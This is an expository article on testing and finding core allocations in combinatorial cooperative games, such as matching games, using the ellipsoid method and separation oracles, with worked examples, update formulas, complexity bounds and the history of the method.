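# Testing the core of combinatorial games with the ellipsoid method and separation oracles

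## Cooperative games, the core and the cost of checking every coalition

A cooperative game is a mathematical model of a group whose members create value together and must agree on how to divide it. The model includes only what each subgroup could obtain on its own, not the bargaining. A division is stable when no subgroup would gain by breaking away, and the core is the set of all stable divisions. Game theorists call rules for picking out acceptable divisions solution concepts. They have proposed many, and Fang (2015), in *Complexity of Core*, counts the core among the most important.

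Checking whether a division meets this definition seems to require comparing it with what every subgroup could get, and a group of 100 people has about 10^30 subgroups. *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization* (Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, 1981) gives a method that avoids checking every item on such a list, but it works for only some games.

### The core as a system of inequalities

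A game is a pair (N, v), where N is a set of n players and v is a function that assigns a value to each coalition. A coalition S is any subset of N, and v(S) is the value its members can secure without anyone else. The empty coalition has value 0. Players can split value among themselves in any proportions.

An allocation is a vector x with one entry x_i for each player i. Write x(S) for the sum of the entries over the players in S. An allocation hands out exactly what the whole group earns, so x(N) = v(N). The excess of a coalition S at x is v(S) − x(S), the amount S would gain by leaving. This is the sign that Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, use; some later authors subtract the other way round. A coalition with positive excess is violated. The core consists of the vectors x that satisfy

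- x(N) = v(N), and
- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than the empty one and N itself.

A set of n players has 2^n subsets. The empty set gives only 0 ≥ 0, and the constraint for N is an equation, so 2^n − 2 inequalities remain.

### A game on four vertices

The games considered here are combinatorial optimisation games, in which v(S) is not listed in a table but defined as the optimal value of a combinatorial problem that coalition S could solve with its own resources. (They are sometimes shortened to "combinatorial games", a term mathematicians usually use for two-player games such as Nim, in which the players take turns and nothing is hidden.) Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Matching Games*, introduce the best-studied family, matching games, with tennis players who form doubles pairs. Each player is a vertex of a graph, an edge joins two players who can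 partner each other, and the weight of the edge is the prize money the pair expects. A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex, so nobody plays in two pairs. The value v(S) is the largest total weight of a matching among the members of S.

In a game with four players, suppose only three pairs can form. Players 1 and 2 expect to win 3 together, players 2 and 3 expect 4, and players 3 and 4 expect 3. These three weights determine the values of all sixteen coalitions.

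| Value | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | the empty coalition, the four single players, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} |
| 3 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} |
| 4 | {2,3}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} |
| 6 | {1,2,3,4} |

The coalition {1,2,3} gets 4 rather than 7 because player 2 can be in only one pair. All four players together do best by forming the two outer pairs, for a total of 6.

An equal split gives each player 1.5. Players 2 and 3 then get 3 together but could win 4 on their own, so their excess is 1 and the equal split is outside the core. The allocation (1, 2, 2, 1) satisfies all fourteen inequalities, so it is in the core. Players 1 and 2 must get at least 3 together, as must players 3 and 4, and the total is 6, so each of these pairs gets exactly 3. If player 2 receives a and player 3 receives b, the allocation is (3 − a, a, b, 3 − b). The remaining constraints are that a and b lie between 0 and 3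 and that a + b ≥ 4. The core is therefore a triangle in the plane of a and b, with corners (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3).

A core can also be empty. Benedek and colleagues give the smallest example among matching games: three players, any two of whom can form a pair worth 1. The three together can still form only one pair, so v(N) = 1. But each of the three pairs demands at least 1, and adding up their demands counts every player twice, so 2x(N) ≥ 3. The players would need 1.5 to keep every pair content and they have 1. (The argument gives each pair weight ½, which makes the weights at each player add up to 1; such balanced weights are the general way of proving a core empty.)

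Matching games also model kidney exchange programmes, in which patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other. When several countries pool their programmes, each country is a player who controls many vertices, one for each of its patient-donor pairs, and v(S) is the value of the best set of exchanges that the countries in S could arrange among themselves. A country or group of countries that gets fewer transplants from the pool than it could arrange alone has a reason to leave. *Optimization Games on Graphs* (Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi, 1997) starts from another family of games, in which each player owns one link of a network and v(S) is the largest flow from a source to a destination that the links owned by S can carry.

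### Cost games

Often the group shares a cost rather than a profit. Then v(S) is the least cost at which coalition S could serve itself, and the core inequalities are reversed. An allocation x is in the core when x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≤ v(S) for every coalition S, so no coalition pays more than it would alone. A coalition has a complaint when x(S) − v(S) is positive.

The triangle is again an example, now with its edges as players. Three streets meet pairwise at three junctions, each street needs a camera at one of its ends, and a camera costs 1. Any two streets share a junction, so one camera serves both and no pair will pay more than 1. Adding the limits for the three pairs counts each street twice, so the three streets together will pay at most 1.5, as before. They need two cameras, which cost 2, so the core is empty. Changing the sign of every value and every payment turns a cost game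 into a profit game, and results for one kind hold for the other with the inequalities reversed.

### Why the list is useless

The four-player game has more values than edge weights, and the gap grows quickly with the number of players. A graph on n vertices has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges. The last column of the table below assumes a computer that checks a billion inequalities a second.

| Players | Edge weights, at most | Inequalities | Time to check them all |
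|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A billion checks a second is optimistic, since each check in a matching game includes finding a best matching. Storage is also impractical, because the values for 50 players take up about nine million gigabytes at eight bytes each. In practice, the limit can be much lower. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) studies games in which each coalition's value is itself the answer to a hard optimisation problem. It found that the 510 proper subsets of a nine-player coalition could be checked quickly against stored values, but that listing the subsets of larger coalitions was not worth the computation.

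Computer scientists judge an algorithm's speed against the length of its input. If the input were the full table of 2^n values, reading the whole table would count as fast, and almost every question about the core would look easy. Deng and Papadimitriou pointed this out and took a weighted graph as the input instead. In their game, unlike a matching game, a coalition earns the weight of every edge between its members, as when cities divide the income from the highways that connect them. (On the four-player graph above, {1,2,3} would then be worth 7.) Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, make the same case with a four-player graph of this type whose five weights encode sixteen values, and argue that listing every value would hide how hard the questions are. So for a game on a graph, "polynomial" has to mean polynomial in the length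 of the graph's description, including its weights.

### Three questions about the core

Given a game in this compact form, there are three things one may want to compute:

- **Core membership.** Is this particular allocation in the core?
- **Core non-emptiness.** Does the core contain any allocation at all?
- **Core allocation.** Find an allocation in the core, if there is one.

An algorithm that finds a core allocation, or reports failure when the core is empty, also determines whether the core is non-empty. A membership test only accepts or rejects a given allocation. Since there are infinitely many allocations, such a test gives no obvious way to find one in the core or to conclude that none exists.

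It also matters what a membership test returns when the answer is no. It might return only "no", whereas a separation routine, or separation oracle, also returns an inequality that every point of the set satisfies and the given point violates. For an allocation outside the core, a violated coalition supplies that inequality. Benedek and colleagues include this in their version of the membership question. Sanità and Verberk (2024) do the same in *A Note on the Core of 2-Matching Games*, where they call the task separating over the core.

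Deng and Papadimitriou thought there was something unfair about a notion of fairness that takes a supercomputer to apply, and they proposed counting computational difficulty against a solution concept. These questions matter even if one rejects that view, because a kidney exchange has to produce an actual division, and somebody may ask for proof that it is stable.

### Polyhedra and linear programs

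A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. The core is a polyhedron, since an equation is equivalent to two inequalities. In the four-player game, it is a triangle. A linear program is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function over a polyhedron. Finding a point in the core is therefore a linear program in which the choice of function does not matter.

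Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each inequality of the original. The dual of maximising c·x subject to Ax ≤ b is minimising b·y subject to yA = c and y ≥ 0. If both programs have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal. In the three-player game, the least total that gives every pair at least 1 is 1.5, and we proved this by multiplying each of the three inequalities by ½ and adding them. Those multipliers are the optimal solution of the dual.

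### The vocabulary of complexity

The encoding length of an input is the number of bits it takes to write it down. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1988), in *Geometric Algorithms and Combinatorial Optimization*, count one bit for an integer's sign plus its binary digits, so a weight of one million takes 21 bits. For a fraction, they add the lengths of the numerator and denominator. The weights in a 100-player matching game, if each is at most a million, therefore take roughly 100,000 bits, or about 13 kilobytes.

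An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed polynomial in the encoding length bounds its number of steps. This is the usual formal substitute for "fast". It is loose, since the polynomial can have a large exponent, but it separates methods that exploit the structure of a problem from methods that try all 2^n cases. An algorithm whose number of steps grows in proportion to a weight, taking a million steps for a weight of one million, does not run in polynomial time, because the encoding length of a number grows only with its logarithm.

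An oracle is a subroutine that an algorithm can call without regard to how it works. Each call counts as one step. Grötschel and colleagues also require that the oracle's answers not be too long, since otherwise reading one could take exponential time. An algorithm that is polynomial under this way of counting runs in oracle-polynomial time. Replacing the oracle with a polynomial-time procedure turns it into an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm.

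The remaining terms concern yes-or-no problems. P is the class of those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, even if it is hard to find. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. Core membership is in coNP whenever v(S) can be computed in polynomial time, because a violated coalition S proves that x is outside the core, and checking this proof only requires comparing x(S) with v(S). A "yes" has no obvious short certificate, since the direct proof checks every coalition.

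A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. Nobody has proved that such problems lie outside P, but most computer scientists believe that they do. For the same game, some of the three core questions can be solvable in polynomial time while others are hard. Benedek and colleagues report a case in which players are split into two groups and each player may form up to three partnerships, all with members of the other group. A core allocation always exists and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one, but testing whether a given allocation is in the core is coNP-complete.

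### Finding a broken inequality

Before 1979, problems with this many inequalities were hard to treat as linear programs because no polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming was known, and even with one, writing the program down would have taken exponential time and space. The size of the program is still an obstacle for any method that lists every inequality. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), on sharing value among creators, reports that its linear program does not fit in memory for even a moderate number of creators.

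Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 version of the ellipsoid method removed the first obstacle, and Grötschel and colleagues saw that it could remove the second as well. The method works with one candidate point at a time. About that point it needs to know whether the point lies in the polyhedron and, if not, one inequality that the point breaks. It makes no other use of the list. For the core, this means that a polynomial-time routine which finds a violated coalition, or correctly reports that there is none, is enough to settle non-emptiness and to find a core allocation too. (The 1981 paper also proves a converse, under conditions: whoever can optimise over a set quickly can separate from it quickly.)

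Finding a violated coalition still means searching 2^n candidates for a coalition S with v(S) − x(S) > 0. But this is a combinatorial problem in its own right, and an algorithm can use the structure of the game to solve it. For some games that structure leads to a violated coalition quickly, while for others the search is NP-hard. When the search is easy, a method for finding a violated inequality can replace the full list of inequalities.

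## How the ellipsoid method works

The ellipsoid method looks for a point of a convex set K by keeping K inside an ellipsoid, the n-dimensional version of an ellipse, and replacing that ellipsoid with a smaller one at every step. It starts from a ball of known radius R that contains K. One step goes like this:

1. Give the centre of the current ellipsoid to the separation routine. If the centre lies in K, stop.
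2. Otherwise take the violated inequality that the routine returns. Move its boundary, without turning it, until it passes through the centre. The boundary now cuts the ellipsoid in half, and K lies entirely in one half.
3. Compute the smallest ellipsoid around that half and return to step 1.

*The Ellipsoid Method*, a chapter of the 1988 book by Grötschel and colleagues, compares this to catching a lion in the Sahara by fencing off ever smaller parts of the desert. The hunt ends with a lion or with an enclosure too small to hold one. The second outcome matters for games, since it is how the method detects an empty set. It requires a guarantee that K, unless it is empty, contains a ball of some known radius r. (The next section shows why the method needs this guarantee.)

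The new ellipsoid in step 3 includes points that the cut has just excluded. A method that Levin and Newman independently proposed in 1965 avoids this by keeping the exact remaining region and cutting through its centre of gravity. Each such cut leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, about 63%, in any dimension (Bland, Goldfarb and Todd, *The Ellipsoid Method*, 1981). But the region gains faces as the cuts accumulate, and finding the centre of gravity of a polytope with many faces in high dimensions is close to impossible. An ellipsoid in 100 dimensions takes 5,150 numbers to describe, however many cuts came before. A ball would take fewer, but the smallest ball around half a ball is the original ball, so the search region would not shrink.

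### The update formulas

The ellipsoid with centre a and matrix A is the set of points x with (x − a)ᵀA⁻¹(x − a) ≤ 1, where A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the lengths of the semi-axes, which run from the centre to the surface along each axis. A ball of radius R has A = R²I, where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the routine returns the inequality c·x ≤ γ and the centre violates it, so c·a > γ. Then K lies in the half where c·x ≤ c·a. The smallest ellipsoid around this half has centre a′ and matrix A′, where

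- b = Ac / √(cᵀAc),
- a′ = a − b/(n + 1),
- A′ = n²/(n² − 1) · (A − 2bbᵀ/(n + 1)).

The vector b leads from the old centre to the point of the ellipsoid where c·x is largest. The new centre lies in the opposite direction, 1/(n + 1) of the way to the surface. The term bbᵀ is the n × n matrix with entries b_i b_j, and subtracting it flattens the ellipsoid in the direction of the cut. The factor in front enlarges the ellipsoid slightly in every direction. One update requires on the order of n² arithmetic operations.

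The number γ no longer appears because the cut goes through the centre, even when the inequality would allow a deeper one. Deep cuts, which use γ, usually speed up the method, but according to *The Ellipsoid Method*, they do not seem to change the order of magnitude of the worst case.

### One step in the plane

If the current ellipsoid is the unit disc and we keep the half with x₁ ≤ 0, then n = 2, a = (0, 0), A = I and c = (1, 0), so b = (1, 0). The new centre is (−1/3, 0). The new matrix is 4/3 · (I − 2bbᵀ/3), which has 4/9 and 4/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new semi-axes are the square roots of the diagonal entries, 2/3 and about 1.155.

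This ellipse covers the half-disc. A point of the half-disc has x₁ = −t with t between 0 and 1, and x₂² ≤ 1 − t². At such a point, the ellipse's formula, (9/4)(x₁ + 1/3)² + (3/4)x₂², is at most 1 − (3/2)t(1 − t), which never exceeds 1. The ellipse touches the half-disc at (−1, 0) and at the two corners (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its vertical semi-axis is about 1.155, so it extends beyond the original disc, which has radius 1, at the top and bottom.

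The area of an ellipse is π times the product of its semi-axes, so the new area is 2/3 × 1.155, or 77%, of the original. The cut removed half of the disc, but the ellipse covering the remaining half is larger than that half, so the area fell by only 23%. A second cut at right angles to the first, keeping x₂ ≤ 0, produces a disc again, with radius 0.77 and 59% of the original area.

The triangular core of the four-player game is a second example. Let x₂ and x₃ be the payoffs of players 2 and 3, since a and b now have other meanings. The triangle consists of the points with x₂ ≤ 3, x₃ ≤ 3 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4. The method starts with a disc of radius 3 around the equal split, (1.5, 1.5), which contains the whole triangle. The equal split violates the inequality of coalition {2,3}, so the routine returns that inequality. The formulas then move the centre to (2.21, 2.21), which is in the core. The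 corresponding allocation gives players 1 and 4 about 0.79 each.

### How fast the volume falls

An ellipsoid is a stretched, shifted ball. Stretching multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so the ratio of the new volume to the old is the same for every ellipsoid and every cut through its centre. It is enough to work it out for the unit ball. In n dimensions the formulas shrink the ball by a factor n/(n + 1) along the cut and stretch it by n/√(n² − 1) in each of the other n − 1 directions. Multiplying these together gives

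vol(E′)/vol(E) = n/(n + 1) · (n²/(n² − 1))^((n−1)/2) < e^(−1/(2(n+1))).

The inequality on the right follows from the fact that 1 + x < e^x for every x other than 0, as de Oliveira Filho (2014), in *The Ellipsoid Method*, points out. The first factor equals 1 − 1/(n + 1), so it is below e^(−1/(n+1)). The fraction n²/(n² − 1) equals 1 + 1/(n² − 1), and raising it to the power (n − 1)/2 gives something below e^(1/(2(n+1))). The product of the two bounds is e^(−1/(2(n+1))). (A longer calculation with power series improves this to e^(−1/(2n)).)

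The ratio depends only on the dimension, unlike the rate of progress of some older methods. The relaxation method of 1954, for example, steps from an infeasible point towards or across the boundary of a violated inequality. Bland and colleagues note that its rate of progress depends on the data, and that it can need exponentially many steps on bad data.

Still, the ratio is close to 1 in high dimensions. For n = 100, each step leaves 99.5% of the volume, so halving it takes about 139 steps.

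### Counting the steps

The volume of a ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius. If K contains a ball of radius r, every ellipsoid contains that ball too, so its volume is at least (r/R)ⁿ times the starting volume. After k steps without success, the volume is less than e^(−k/(2(n+1))) times the starting volume. Both bounds cannot hold once k reaches 2n(n + 1) · ln(R/r), so the method must find a point of K by then. The factor n + 1 comes from the rate at which the ellipsoids shrink, and the factor n comes from the exponent in (r/R)ⁿ.

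For the triangle in the four-player game, R is 3 and the largest inscribed circle has a radius r of about 0.59, so the bound is 19 steps, though the method needed only one. The table below assumes R/r is one million.

| Dimension n | Steps, at most | Inequalities for a core with n players |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 11,600 | about 1 million |
| 50 | about 70,500 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | about 279,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

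The bound does not depend on the number of inequalities. Grötschel and colleagues describe the method as "very insensitive to the number of constraints". When the input lists m inequalities, the separation routine can scan the list in about m · n operations per step, and m affects the running time only through this scan.

R and r are computed from the inequalities, but they need not depend on m. A corner of a polyhedron is the solution of n of its inequalities taken as equations, so the number of digits in those n inequalities limits how far the corner can be from the origin, however many other inequalities there are. A similar argument gives a lower limit on the volume of a bounded polyhedron whose volume is not zero. The limit on distance can be very large and the limit on volume very small, but the step count contains only their logarithms.

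The same argument works without a known r but proves less. In the book's version, the method returns either a point within ε of K or an ellipsoid of volume at most ε that contains K, in time polynomial in n, log R and log 1/ε. *Randomized k-server in polynomial time* (2026), on moving k servers to meet requests as they arrive, still uses the theorem in this form. *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* (2026) bounds width instead of volume. After O(n² log(n/ε)) calls, either the method has found a point of K or the part of K in the unit ball is at most ε wide in one of the directions the routine returned.

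### From finding a point to finding the best point

The method described so far stops at the first point it finds in K, but to maximise a linear function w·x over K, it must continue. If a centre z lies in K, the method records z and cuts through it with the inequality w·x ≥ w·z. This is called an objective cut, and it discards only points that are no better than z. If the centre lies outside K, the method cuts as before with the inequality from the routine, which is called a feasibility cut. The update formulas are the same for both, with c = −w for an objective cut.

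In the four-player game, the core allocation that is best for player 2 has x₂ = 3. When we search for it from the same starting disc, the ellipsoid method produces the following centres.

| Centre (x₂, x₃) | What the routine finds | Half kept |
|---|---|---|
| (1.50, 1.50) | players 2 and 3 are 1 short | x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3 |
| (2.21, 2.21) | in the core | x₂ ≥ 2.21 |
| (3.15, 1.74) | player 1 gets −0.15 | x₂ ≤ 3.15 |
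| (2.52, 2.05) | in the core | x₂ ≥ 2.52 |
| (2.94, 1.84) | in the core | x₂ ≥ 2.94 |

The best value of x₂ so far is 2.94, which is a lower bound on the maximum. The largest x₂ in the last ellipse, 3.78, is an upper bound, because any allocation that improves on 2.94 must lie inside that ellipse. Bland and colleagues suggest stopping when the two bounds are close enough.

To show that the recorded points approach the optimum, the proof uses a region of good points with positive volume. Let x* be an optimal point, and start the method at a point x₀ around which K contains a ball of radius r. The slice of that ball through x₀ at right angles to w, joined to x*, forms a cone, which lies in K because K is convex. No cut removes a point of K that is better than the best recorded point, so the tip of the cone above that point's level lies in every ellipsoid. The tip is a scaled copy of the cone,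 so if the remaining gap to the optimum is a fraction δ of the initial gap, the tip has δⁿ of the cone's volume. Because the tip must fit inside the shrinking ellipsoids, δ must shrink too.

In de Oliveira Filho's analysis, the method gets within ε of the optimum after (2n² + 2n) log(2R²‖w‖/(rε)) steps, rounded up, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. As before, this is of order n² times a logarithm. In 100 dimensions, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 46,500 steps. That is slow, but the number of steps per digit does not grow, as polynomial time requires when ε is part of the input. If the set is a suitable polyhedron, rounding can also turn the approximate answer into an exact one.

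A method that only finds feasible points can also optimise in other ways. One is to combine a linear program with its dual, because a pair of feasible solutions with equal values is optimal. This is unsuitable for the core, because the dual has one variable for each coalition and the method is sensitive to the number of variables, n. Another is to guess a target value, test whether any point of K reaches it, and bisect. If the target is too high, the set is empty and the method may have to run until the volume bound stops it. Objective cuts avoid both problems, and Bland and colleagues thought they were probably the most efficient choice in practice.

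### Rounding

The formula for b contains a square root, so the new centre is usually irrational even when every input is rational, and a computer has to round it. Rounding the centre shifts the ellipsoid, and rounding the matrix changes its shape. The rounded ellipsoid may no longer cover the half it was supposed to cover, and if it misses part of K, the volume argument fails.

Grötschel and colleagues deal with this in the 1981 paper by making every ellipsoid slightly too large. They replace the factor n²/(n² − 1) with (2n² + 3)/(2n²), then round every entry to a fixed number p of binary digits after the point. In the unit-disc example, this raises the factor from 1.333 to 1.375 and lengthens each semi-axis by about 1.6%, so the area falls to 79% rather than 77%. The enlargement must be enough to absorb the rounding errors while still letting the volume fall.

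They take N = 4n² times the same logarithm as before, again rounded up, and set p = 5N. So the number of steps roughly doubles in high dimensions, and p is polynomial in the length of the input. The separation routine may also make a small error. The proof shows that after k steps no semi-axis is longer than R · 2^(k/2) or shorter than R/2^k, so the entries of A cannot grow out of control.

N and p can be very large even though they are polynomial. With n = 100, R = 100, r = 0.01, an objective of length 1 and ε one millionth, N is 1.16 million and p is 5.8 million digits for each of the matrix's 10,000 entries. This version of the method is impractical to run, but it serves its purpose, which is to prove that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

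### Where the method came from

The method began in the Soviet Union as a way to minimise convex functions, including those with sharp corners where derivatives do not exist. In 1970 Naum Shor found that stretching the space after each step speeds up such searches. David Yudin and Arkadi Nemirovski were studying the more abstract question of how close one can get to a minimum with a limited number of function evaluations. The centre-of-gravity method needed few evaluations, but nobody could carry out the other calculations it required. In 1976 Yudin and Nemirovski replaced its polytopes with ellipsoids, which may take up to n times as many steps but makes each step easy. According to Bland and colleagues, their description was rather cryptic, and Shor gave the first fully explicit statement in 1977. Yudin and Nemirovski had noticed that their method was a special case of Shor's stretching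 method.

Leonid Khachiyan's four-page paper of February 1979 applied the method to linear inequalities with integer coefficients. He made it run in polynomial time by specifying a starting radius and limits on the number of steps and digits. The paper contained no proofs. Subramanian recounts in INFORMS's *Revisiting “The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979”* (2026) that a blurry photocopy of the paper reached a conference in Oberwolfach that May, and that Péter Gács and László Lovász proved the results in a couple of days at Stanford.

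Newspapers then badly misreported Khachiyan's result. The Guardian implied that he had solved the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities and is NP-hard. The New York Times ran the story on its front page and suggested that the result might affect secret codes. Khachiyan, Yudin and Nemirovski shared the 1982 Fulkerson Prize, according to Nemirovski's CV at Georgia Tech.

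The excitement about practical uses did not last. Grötschel (2012), in *Linear Programming Stories*, calls the method a failure in practical computation. The simplex method, the standard way to solve linear programs since the 1940s, was much faster on ordinary problems, and Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm was fast in practice and polynomial in the worst case. But both work from a complete list of the inequalities, which the ellipsoid method does not need. Three groups independently saw what this meant for combinatorial problems: Karp and Papadimitriou, Padberg and Rao, and Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver.

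## Why optimisation and separation are equally hard

The ellipsoid method turns a separation routine into a routine for maximising linear functions. The reverse conversion also exists, but it is harder to see because it has to produce inequalities from a routine that returns points. Grötschel and colleagues proved both directions in 1981. A fast way to optimise over the core of a game therefore also gives a fast way to separate from it.

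How hard each problem looks depends on how the set K is given. If K comes as a list of inequalities, separation is trivial, since one can substitute the point into each inequality, and optimisation is linear programming. If K comes as a list of corners, optimisation is trivial and separation takes a linear program. Translating one list into the other is no way out. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces and 2^n corners. The convex hull of the 2n points with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0 has 2n corners and 2^n faces. (In three dimensions it is the octahedron.)

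### The two problems with errors allowed

A linear function can have its maximum at an irrational point. Over the unit disc, for example, x₁ + x₂ is largest at (1/√2, 1/√2), which no algorithm can write down in full. The theorem therefore uses weak versions of both problems, which allow an error ε:

- **Weak optimisation.** Given a rational vector c and a rational ε > 0, find a rational point y that lies within ε of K and satisfies c·x ≤ c·y + ε for every x in K.
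- **Weak separation.** Given a rational point y and a rational ε > 0, either report that y lies within ε of K, or find a rational vector c of length at least 1 such that c·x ≤ c·y + ε for every x in K.

Without the condition on the length of c, a vector close to zero would pass as an answer for every y.

Both problems concern a convex body K, given with a centre a₀ and two radii r and R, such that K contains the ball of radius r around a₀ and lies in the ball of radius R around a₀. The input includes a₀, r, R and ε. By Theorem 3.1 of the 1981 paper, any class of convex bodies has a polynomial-time algorithm for weak separation if and only if it has one for weak optimisation.

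One direction of the equivalence, from separation to optimisation, uses the ellipsoid method with objective cuts, which needs only polynomially many steps and digits. Each step takes polynomial time because a polynomial-time separation routine can only return vectors with polynomially many digits.

### Polarity

For the other direction, shift K so that a₀ is the origin. The polar of K is the set

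K* = {u : u·x ≤ 1 for every x in K}.

Each point u of K* stands for an inequality, u·x ≤ 1, that holds throughout K. Taking the polar twice gives K back.

The polar K* is also a convex body with known radii. It contains the ball of radius 1/R, because every x in K has length at most R, so u·x ≤ 1 whenever u has length at most 1/R. It lies in the ball of radius 1/r, because if u is in K*, the point of length r in the direction of u belongs to K, so r times the length of u is at most 1.

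Take the square with corners (±1, ±1). The largest value of u·x over the square is |u₁| + |u₂|, so the polar is the set where |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1, a smaller square standing on one corner. Each corner of the original square gives a side of the polar, and each side gives a corner. For example, the corner (1, 1) gives the side u₁ + u₂ = 1, and the side x₁ = 1 gives the corner (1, 0). The cube and the octahedron are related in the same way.

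The key lemma is that an algorithm for optimising over K can be used to separate points from K*. To test whether a point v is in K*, we maximise v·x over K. If the maximum is at most 1, v is in K* by definition. Otherwise, the maximum occurs at some z in K with v·z > 1. Since z is in K, every u in K* satisfies z·u ≤ 1, but v violates this inequality. For the square and v = (0.8, 0.6), the maximum is 1.4, at the corner (1, 1), so v lies outside the polar and the inequality u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 separates it from the polar.

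With errors, the argument needs a little more care. Run weak optimisation with error εr, which returns a point z within εr of K.

- If v·z ≤ 1, the true maximum is at most 1 + εr, so v/(1 + εr) is in K*. That point has length at most 1/r, and v is εr times that length away from it, so v is within ε of K*.
- If v·z > 1, let z₀ be a point of K within εr of z. Any u in K* has length at most 1/r, so z·u ≤ z₀·u + ε ≤ 1 + ε < z·v + ε. This is the inequality that weak separation asks for. (If z is shorter than 1, one stretches it and starts with a smaller error to compensate.)

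Now suppose we can optimise over K and want to separate from K. By the lemma, we can separate from K*. The ellipsoid method then lets us optimise over K*, since we know its two radii. Applying the lemma to K*, we can separate from its polar, which is K.

Suppose, for example, that a routine can maximise linear functions over the square, and we want an inequality that cuts off the point y = (1.5, 0.5). We look for a u in the polar with u·y > 1. The ellipsoid method maximises u·y over the polar, starting from the disc of radius 1/r = 1. At each centre u, it calls the routine to find the largest value of u·x on the square.

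| Centre u | Largest u·x on the square | u·y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.32, 0.11) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| (0.53, 0.18) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| (0.67, 0.22) | 0.89 | 1.11 |

All four centres lie in the polar, because no value in the middle column exceeds 1. The fourth centre gives the inequality 0.67x₁ + 0.22x₂ ≤ 1, which holds on the whole square and fails at y. This inequality does not define one of the square's four sides, but weak separation does not require it to.

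If we can optimise over K and over L, the theorem implies that we can also optimise over their intersection, provided we know a ball inside it. Optimising over each set separately may not give a point in the intersection, because the best point of K may lie outside L and vice versa. But the theorem also lets us separate points from K and from L, so we can separate a point from the intersection by testing it against K and then against L. Applying the theorem again, we can optimise over the intersection.

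### Why the method needs to know two balls

An outer radius is usually, but not always, easy to find. *Hesse's Redemption* (2025), which studies convex polynomials, stresses that the equivalence needs effective bounds on the solutions even when approximate answers are enough. *Equivalence of Convex Problem Geometry and Computational Complexity* (Freund and Vera, 2009) cites a family of sets, defined by inequalities between matrices, for which the known R is doubly exponential. In that case log R is exponential, and so is the ellipsoid method's step count.

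The inner ball is a less natural assumption. Grötschel and colleagues made it "for purely technical reasons", but they also proved that without some such assumption no algorithm exists, even a slow one. Their proof uses an adversary who answers the algorithm's queries.

A needle is the set of all points in the plane within distance r of a line segment that starts at the origin. The segment has length t ≤ 1 and makes an angle φ between 0° and 90° with the horizontal axis. The algorithm has to maximise x₁ + x₂ over a needle without being given t, φ or r. It is given that the needle lies in the disc of radius 2 around the origin and has the origin in its interior. It can query any point, and the adversary must either confirm that the point is in the needle or return a line that separates the point from the needle.

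The adversary keeps a provisional needle instead of choosing one in advance. It has full length, t = 1, and contains none of the points asked about so far, except perhaps the origin. If the next point lies outside the needle, he returns a line that separates them. If it lies inside, he turns the needle by a tiny angle and makes it thinner, so that the new needle misses the point but fits inside the old one. His earlier lines therefore remain correct, and he returns a line that separates the point from the new needle.

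However many questions the algorithm asks, the answers fit both the provisional needle and one half as long with the same angle and thickness. The maximum of x₁ + x₂ over a needle is t(cos φ + sin φ) + r√2. Since cos φ + sin φ is at least 1 for these angles, the two maxima differ by at least ½. With ε = 0.1, no point is a correct answer for both needles, so the adversary can always choose one for which the algorithm's answer is wrong. If the algorithm knew r, the adversary could not keep making the needle thinner.

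In the 1988 book, Grötschel and colleagues reworded the weak problems so that going from separation to optimisation requires only the outer ball. In the new wording, the answer only has to do almost as well as points deep in K, meaning points at least ε from the boundary, and the algorithm may report instead that there are no such points. For a very thin needle that report is correct. But it would be equally correct for an empty set, so it does not settle whether K contains anything. This matters for games, because the core has no deep points at all: it lies in the plane x(N) = v(N). (The next section deals with such flat sets.)

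Freund and Vera measured how much the shape of a set affects the difficulty of finding a point in it. For certain families of sets, any algorithm that relies on a separation routine needs at least log₂(R/r) − 1 calls, rounded down, on some set in the family. When R/r is one million, this is only 18 calls, far below the ellipsoid method's bound of about 2n² ln(R/r), but it shows that the worst-case number of calls must grow with R/r.

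They also found a way to run the method without knowing R or r. They place the set at height 1 in a space with one more dimension and draw rays from a chosen point at height 0 through every point of the set. The rays form a cone, which always reaches into the unit ball around its tip, so the method can start from that ball. The number of steps still depends on R and r, although the algorithm never uses them. If the set is empty, the method runs forever, because without r it has no volume at which to stop.

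### When the routine only says yes or no

A membership test alone can require exponentially many queries, even in one dimension. Suppose K is an interval of length 2 somewhere between −R and R, where R is one million. After half a million queries, all answered "no", there is still a gap longer than 2 between the tested points, and K could be in it. Writing R takes only about 20 binary digits, so the number of queries is exponential in the input size. A separation routine would also show which side of each tested point K lies on, so 20 halvings would find it. *Geometric Methods in Combinatorial Optimization* (Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, 1984) describes the ellipsoid method as binary search generalised to n dimensions.

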